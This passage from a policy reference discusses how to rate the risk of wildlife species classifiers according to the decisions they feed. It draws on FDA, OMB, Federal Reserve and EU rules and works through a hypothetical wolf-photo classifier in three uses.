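| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

This grid is easier to apply than FDA's scheme because a provider can take the software's role from its stated purpose, but its actual role can differ. For example, a bat-call program meant only to inform a surveyor would go in the right-hand column. Yet if it labels no recording as a listed species, American survey rules allow the species to be treated as probably absent without anyone listening to the recordings. FDA's question about what other evidence exists would show that this finding rested on the software alone.

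### The US government's "principal basis" test

The US government has a single test for the AI that federal agencies use themselves. In an April 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights or privacy; access to things like housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets. A system that meets this test is high-impact even with human oversight. Agencies have to test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal. They have to stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements.

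Under a footnote in the memo, AI can be part of a decision pipeline in a high-impact area without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A species label could be classified either way. An official who rules on the lynx relies on an occupancy estimate and may never see a label, but the estimate may be based almost entirely on labels.

OMB's description of risk includes AI that merely informs a decision, AI that works in the background or silently fails to act, and AI repurposed for a context nobody intended. A filter that sets photos aside as empty fits this description well, but the duties OMB imposes apply only to AI that passes its principal-basis test.

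The current memo also has no environmental category, although its predecessor had one. The 2024 memo treated AI as "safety-impacting" if it was a principal basis for decisions that could significantly affect the climate or environment, including by causing irreversible damage, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The 2025 memo merged this group with "rights-impacting" AI, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An unchecked whale detector that closed a federal fishery would have met the 2024 definition but does not clearly fit the current one. The White House list of OMB memos shows no replacement for the 2025 memo up to 24 June 2026.

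The Canadian government's questionnaire for automated decision systems, which Tan and colleagues mention, covers environmental as well as social and economic impact. Under the accompanying directive, a system's rating depends partly on whether a decision's effects, including those on ecosystems, are reversible.

### Models that feed other models in banks

Banks often link models in chains, where a forecast of house prices may feed a forecast of defaults, which feeds an estimate of losses. In April 2026 the US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It advises banks to assess models individually and together, because models depend on each other and may share data, assumptions or methods that fail at the same time. The consultancy Management Solutions notes that the 2011 version already included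 this advice.

Under the newer guidance, a model's risk depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on features such as complexity and input quality. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the output and how important the model's purpose is. Even a sound and accurate model can be high-risk if someone misapplies it.

The Federal Reserve suggests that for a model a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. This would suit a photo classifier whose labels don't yet affect any decision. If a bank starts to use a model beyond its original purpose, the Federal Reserve advises it to consider further analysis of the new use.

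The Federal Reserve's guidance is not enforceable, and it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary classifiers but leaves out generative AI and AI agents.

### A step-by-step assessment

No scheme above has every part a wildlife agency would need. The procedure below is this reference's own combination of those schemes, and nobody has tried it in practice. It rates one use of a classifier at a time, so the same software can have several ratings.

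1. **List the uses.** An agency starts from a decision and traces the evidence back to every classifier that contributed to it. A provider lists the uses it knows about.
2. **Rate the influence as low or high.** It is low if other evidence would normally lead to the right decision even when the labels are wrong. That evidence has to have independent errors, so a second survey with the same software doesn't count.
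3. **Rate the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high.** Harm to species and habitats counts, as well as harm to people. The rating ignores how good the classifier is.
4. **Ask whether people could undo the decision and whether they would notice the error in time.** If both are unlikely, raise the rating from the table below by one level.
5. **Carry measured error rates through to the decision.** The agency estimates how likely the classifier's errors are to change the decision. If this probability is below a limit set in advance, the rating falls by one level.
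6. **Set duties that match the rating.**
7. **Reassess when the model or its use changes.** OMB treats a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of an AI system as a "significant modification", just like a change in its performance.

The table for steps 2 and 3 gives the same ratings as FDA's two examples.

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
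| Low influence | Low | Low | Medium |
| High influence | Low | Medium | High |

The FDA mentions step 4 only in a footnote, noting that some risk tools also consider whether anyone can detect the harm. Detectability matters more in conservation, where a missed whale or a felled roost tree usually leaves no sign of the mistake.

The limit in step 5 should be set before the measurement. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority should publicly fix an acceptable probability of failure, and the conditions it applies to, before anyone tests the system. They consider this a value judgement that engineers shouldn't make during testing. They follow the example of aviation, where engineers determine how critical each function of an aircraft is and how often it may fail. For flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. Because the limit depends on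 what a component does, aviation already rates parts by their position.

Levy and Perl's test measures how often small random changes to an input cause a wrong label. It wouldn't show how a classifier performs in a new forest or on an unfamiliar species, so a wildlife agency would have to test it on a checked sample of its own photos. Without such a sample, the rating from step 4 doesn't change.

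The duties in step 6 could increase with the rating as follows.

| Rating | Duties |
|---|---|
| Low | Record the software version with each label and keep the photos |
| Medium | Also check a random sample, including discarded photos, correct the estimate and compare versions after each update |
| High | Also have a person confirm each label before anyone acts on it, require a second kind of evidence and let affected people object |

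Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also match human involvement to a model's risk. They propose that people monitor low-risk systems and step in when something goes wrong, but take an active part in the decisions of riskier ones.

### One classifier in three positions

Suppose a classifier for camera-trap photos labels 90 percent of wolf photos correctly and mislabels one in a thousand photos of other animals as "wolf". The figures in this example are invented. The EU's AI Act would put the classifier in its lowest risk tier, or not cover it at all, in each of the three positions below.

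#### Sorting a museum's photos

A museum runs the classifier on an archive of 200,000 animal photos to find wolf pictures for an exhibition. If the archive has 1,000 wolf photos, the classifier finds 900 of them and adds 199 false ones, which a curator can quickly remove. The classifier has a lot of influence because nobody else will search the archive, but the worst outcome is that the exhibition misses a good picture. The rating is low, so the museum only has to keep the photos and record the classifier's version.

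The rating would change if the museum uploaded the labels to a public database. Other people could then build range maps from them, and the museum would probably not know. The museum could still help by marking the labels as unchecked and listing the software version with each one.

#### Feeding a national trend

A national monitoring programme collects 100,000 animal photos a year and uses the number that show wolves as an index of abundance. Experts check every photo labelled "wolf". Between two surveys, the number of photos that really show a wolf falls from 1,000 to 750, a decline of 25 percent.

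Without experts, the index would fall from 999 to 774, or by about 22 percent. The experts remove the false labels, so it falls from 900 to 675, the correct 25 percent. Up to this point the checks work very well.

A software update between the surveys could undo this. If it lowers recall from 90 to 80 percent, the experts confirm only 600 wolves in the second survey. The decline then appears to be 33 percent, above the Red List's 30 percent threshold for a Vulnerable species. Experts who see only photos labelled "wolf" can't notice the wolves that the new version missed.

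A small random sample of the remaining photos wouldn't help much either. About 100 of the 99,001 other photos show a missed wolf in the first survey, and about 150 of the 99,301 do in the second. A sample of 1,000 would therefore contain one or two missed wolves in either year, too few to show that recall has changed. Running the old and new versions of the classifier on the same photos would reveal the change for very little money, but not a fall in recall with another cause, such as blurrier cameras. To detect that, the experts would need to concentrate on photos where the classifier almost chose "wolf".

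So the classifier's influence is low for false wolves, because experts check them. It is high for missed wolves until someone compares the versions and looks for them. The consequence is high because a wrong national trend could lead to the species losing its protection. The rating is high with expert confirmation alone and medium with both kinds of check. Step 4 doesn't raise the rating, because later surveys would probably correct the mistake before wolves disappeared.

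#### Triggering a cull or a closure

When the classifier is the last step in the pipeline, one "wolf" label in a grazing district automatically produces a permit to shoot a wolf, and nobody looks at the photo. Suppose the cameras in a district without resident wolves take 2,000 photos of other animals in a season. If the classifier has a 0.1 percent chance of mislabeling each one as a wolf and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "wolf" label is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86 percent. Of 50 such districts, about 43 would get a permit. Real errors cluster in some districts, so the number would probably be lower.

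The classifier has high influence because it alone produces the permit. A permit might lead to the death of one wolf that was only passing through, so the consequence is medium, and the table gives a medium rating. But nobody can undo the death, and nobody has a reason to recheck the photo, so step 4 raises the rating to high.

If the same label closed the district to walkers for a week, a false alarm would cause some inconvenience, and people could reopen the paths as soon as someone looked at the photo. The rating would be medium at most, although the classifier and its error rate are the same.

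The agency could keep the automatic permits and demand a better classifier. Holding the chance of a false permit below 1 percent per district would require software that mislabels no more than about one photo in 200,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take a test on about 600,000 photos of other animals, with none mislabeled as a wolf. Having an expert check each wolf label would take far less work, about 100 photos for all 50 districts.

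If an expert wrongly accepted one in ten of the false labels, each district would still have an 18 percent chance of a false permit, so about nine districts in 50 would get one. The duties for a high rating therefore include a second kind of evidence, such as DNA from droppings.

| | Museum archive | National trend | Automatic permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | High | Low, if someone also looks for missed wolves | High |
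| Consequence | Low | High | Medium |
| Can people undo a wrong decision? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| What the errors can do | Hide some good pictures | Make a 25 percent decline look like 33 percent | Produce a false permit in most wolf-free districts |
| Rating | Low | Medium | High |

### Is everything upstream of something?

Rain gauges, road maps and spreadsheets also contribute to decisions about wolves. If a place in the pipeline is enough to create duties, those duties could apply to almost any software. OMB's principal-basis test avoids this, but it may exclude a classifier that strongly affects the decision through an estimate.

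Starting from the decision is much easier, because an agency can list its own decisions but nobody can list everything that people might do with a free classifier. The agency can then ask which inputs could change each decision, and rule out many of them. In the earlier example of logging and a rare owl, the same classifier error often changed the decision when the true figure was close to the threshold, but almost never when it was far away.

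Nobody knows before the survey how close the estimate will be to the threshold. An agency would have to use a plausible range, perhaps from the last survey, and accept that some ratings will be wrong. Even finding out that an input doesn't matter takes some work. The Federal Reserve's approach of keeping immaterial models on a watch list takes little effort and would handle most such inputs.

### Who knows what happens to the labels

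Providers can't foresee every use of their software. Tan and colleagues point out that even companies that run machine-learning platforms may be unable to tell whether customers are causing harm, because they can't access the customers' data. Providers know even less about how people use software they download and run on their own computers.

This is a good reason not to make providers rate positions, but agencies can rate them without much help from providers. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate models they buy, even when the seller keeps the code secret. OMB tells agencies without access to a model's code or data to test it by querying it or by giving the vendor test data. An open classifier is easier to test, since the agency can run it on its own photos.

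The agency can test a classifier only if it knows one was used, and it may not know this when it buys a finished occupancy estimate from a contractor. It could require the contractor to state which software and version produced the labels, and refuse estimates without this information. This wouldn't work for records that someone downloaded from a public database years ago, because there is no contract.

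### What it would cost small groups

Many wildlife surveys depend on volunteers or a few researchers with short-term grants. Checking 1,000 photos at ten seconds each takes about three hours, which most groups could manage. Finding someone who can tell apart similar species of moth or bat is harder, and rare species need far more checks.

Rating classifiers by their place in the decision pipeline would spare groups from checks if their results don't affect any decision. If a ministry later used a volunteer group's count to set a hunting quota, that use would create the duty to check the classifier, and the ministry should pay for the checks. In practice, the ministry might instead make the checks a condition of the group's next grant, or stop using the group's data.

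Exempting small organisations would be simpler, but a team of three could run the detector used to close a fishery. The Federal Reserve generally exempts smaller banks but not those with a lot of exposure to model risk, and an exemption here would need the same exception. OMB's exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration is a better model. It would let a group try a classifier without the full duties, as long as nobody made lasting decisions from the results.

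Duties can also do harm by ending a survey. A park that can't afford checked labels may be left with a ten-year-old count or no data at all, and either can lead to worse decisions than an imperfect classifier. A fair assessment would therefore compare the probability of a wrong decision with and without the classifier. The schemes for drugs and banks need to consider this less often, because drug companies and banks can usually afford better evidence.

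### Ratings that favour the person who makes them

An agency that wants fewer duties can claim that a classifier has little influence, for example because a biologist signs the final report. The FDA acknowledges that rating a model's risk takes judgement. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers, who criticises the EU's AI Act for largely letting providers certify themselves. An agency that rates its own pipeline has a similar conflict of interest.

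One safeguard is to count a reviewer as independent evidence only for the kinds of errors they have been shown to catch. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most of the simple errors but missed most of those that required understanding the rules. Unlike a signature, a test with a few planted errors would show which kinds of errors a reviewer catches.

Outside scrutiny also helps. The Federal Reserve recommends that experts with enough independence and standing to force changes challenge a bank's models. OMB requires someone who didn't help develop a high-impact system to review its impact assessment, and tells agencies to publish summaries when they decide that a presumed high-impact use doesn't qualify. A wildlife agency could publish its ratings with the decision, so a fishing crew or a conservation group could dispute them.

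### Keeping the tiers and holding the decision-maker responsible

There is a strong case for leaving tiers based on use as they are, and making whoever takes the final decision responsible for the evidence. The decision-maker knows the threshold, the other evidence and the consequences of each mistake, while the provider may know none of them. Tiers based on use also let providers work out their tier before release. Courts and auditors find it easier to hold one agency to account than a chain of five organisations, each responsible for a small part of an error. The US rules for bat surveys show that an agency can control software well without an AI law.

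The main reply is that few decision-makers control both the software and the survey rules, as the Fish and Wildlife Service does. An official who receives a table of occupancy estimates controls neither, and making that official responsible doesn't supply the missing error rates.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite research on the "moral crumple zone", in which people near the end of the process take the blame for the failures of an AI system that they couldn't understand. They also cite Green's argument that people can't perform the oversight that policies require, so these policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate.

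These criticisms are stronger against relying on an individual reviewer than against making an agency responsible. Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, and an agency that tests software and refuses bad evidence is an example of that. A defender of the current tiers could accept both criticisms and conclude that agencies need better rules for evidence instead of new tiers for classifiers.

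Levy and Perl would instead move responsibility towards developers, who would need a certificate before release. This suits their case study, an automatic braking system, because the developer knows what the car will do with the output. A certificate for a general species classifier would cover only the tested conditions, and error rates vary greatly between cameras, so the agency would still have to measure them on its own photos.

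Lawmakers could also keep the present approach and add conservation decisions to the list of high-risk uses. This would cover software sold for status reviews, but not a general classifier that its provider offers only for identifying animals. An agency that used such a classifier in a status review might then count as its provider under the AI Act and have to produce technical documentation for a model it didn't build. Many agencies would find this harder than any of the duties in the assessment above, and some would probably go back to sorting by hand.

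### Three lighter duties

Some duties would help in most pipelines even without a rating. Providers could publish error rates by class and region, survey teams could check a sample of their own labels, and anyone who changes a classifier could announce the new version.

Published error rates would be free for users and would let an agency rule out a classifier that performs poorly on the species it cares about. They would also make it possible to apply performance thresholds like those Ammar and colleagues recommend. But the tables would have large gaps. SpeciesNet has 2,498 categories, so testing each on 100 photos from one region would take about 250,000 labelled photos that the developers hadn't used for training. Wildlife Insights has far more labelled images than that, but many rare species have fewer than 100 photos anywhere, and a provider would have to mark those species as untested.

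A regional figure is also a poor basis for correcting an estimate. As in the lynx example, an error of two percentage points in specificity can more than double the estimate for a rare species.

A verified subsample avoids this because it measures the errors where they happen. For an estimate, it is the most informative of the three duties, and the burden falls on the team that benefits from a better result. It is weakest for rare species, as the missed wolves show, unless the experts check doubtful photos more often and weight the results accordingly.

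Version notices are the cheapest measure. Users can't learn how accurate a classifier is from them, but they can learn when to stop comparing new labels with old ones. For the national wolf trend, a notice would help more than 1,000 extra checks, provided that the old version is still available and the programme has kept its photos. Sellers of online services often retire old versions, so a notice would have to come early enough for users to run both versions on the same photos.

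The three duties help to different degrees in the three positions. The museum needs only a version number. For the trend, the programme needs a version notice and a checked sample, and published error rates would help it choose its software. With automatic permits, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce a false permit in most wolf-free districts even if it were perfectly documented, and only having someone look at the photo before a hunter sets out would prevent it.
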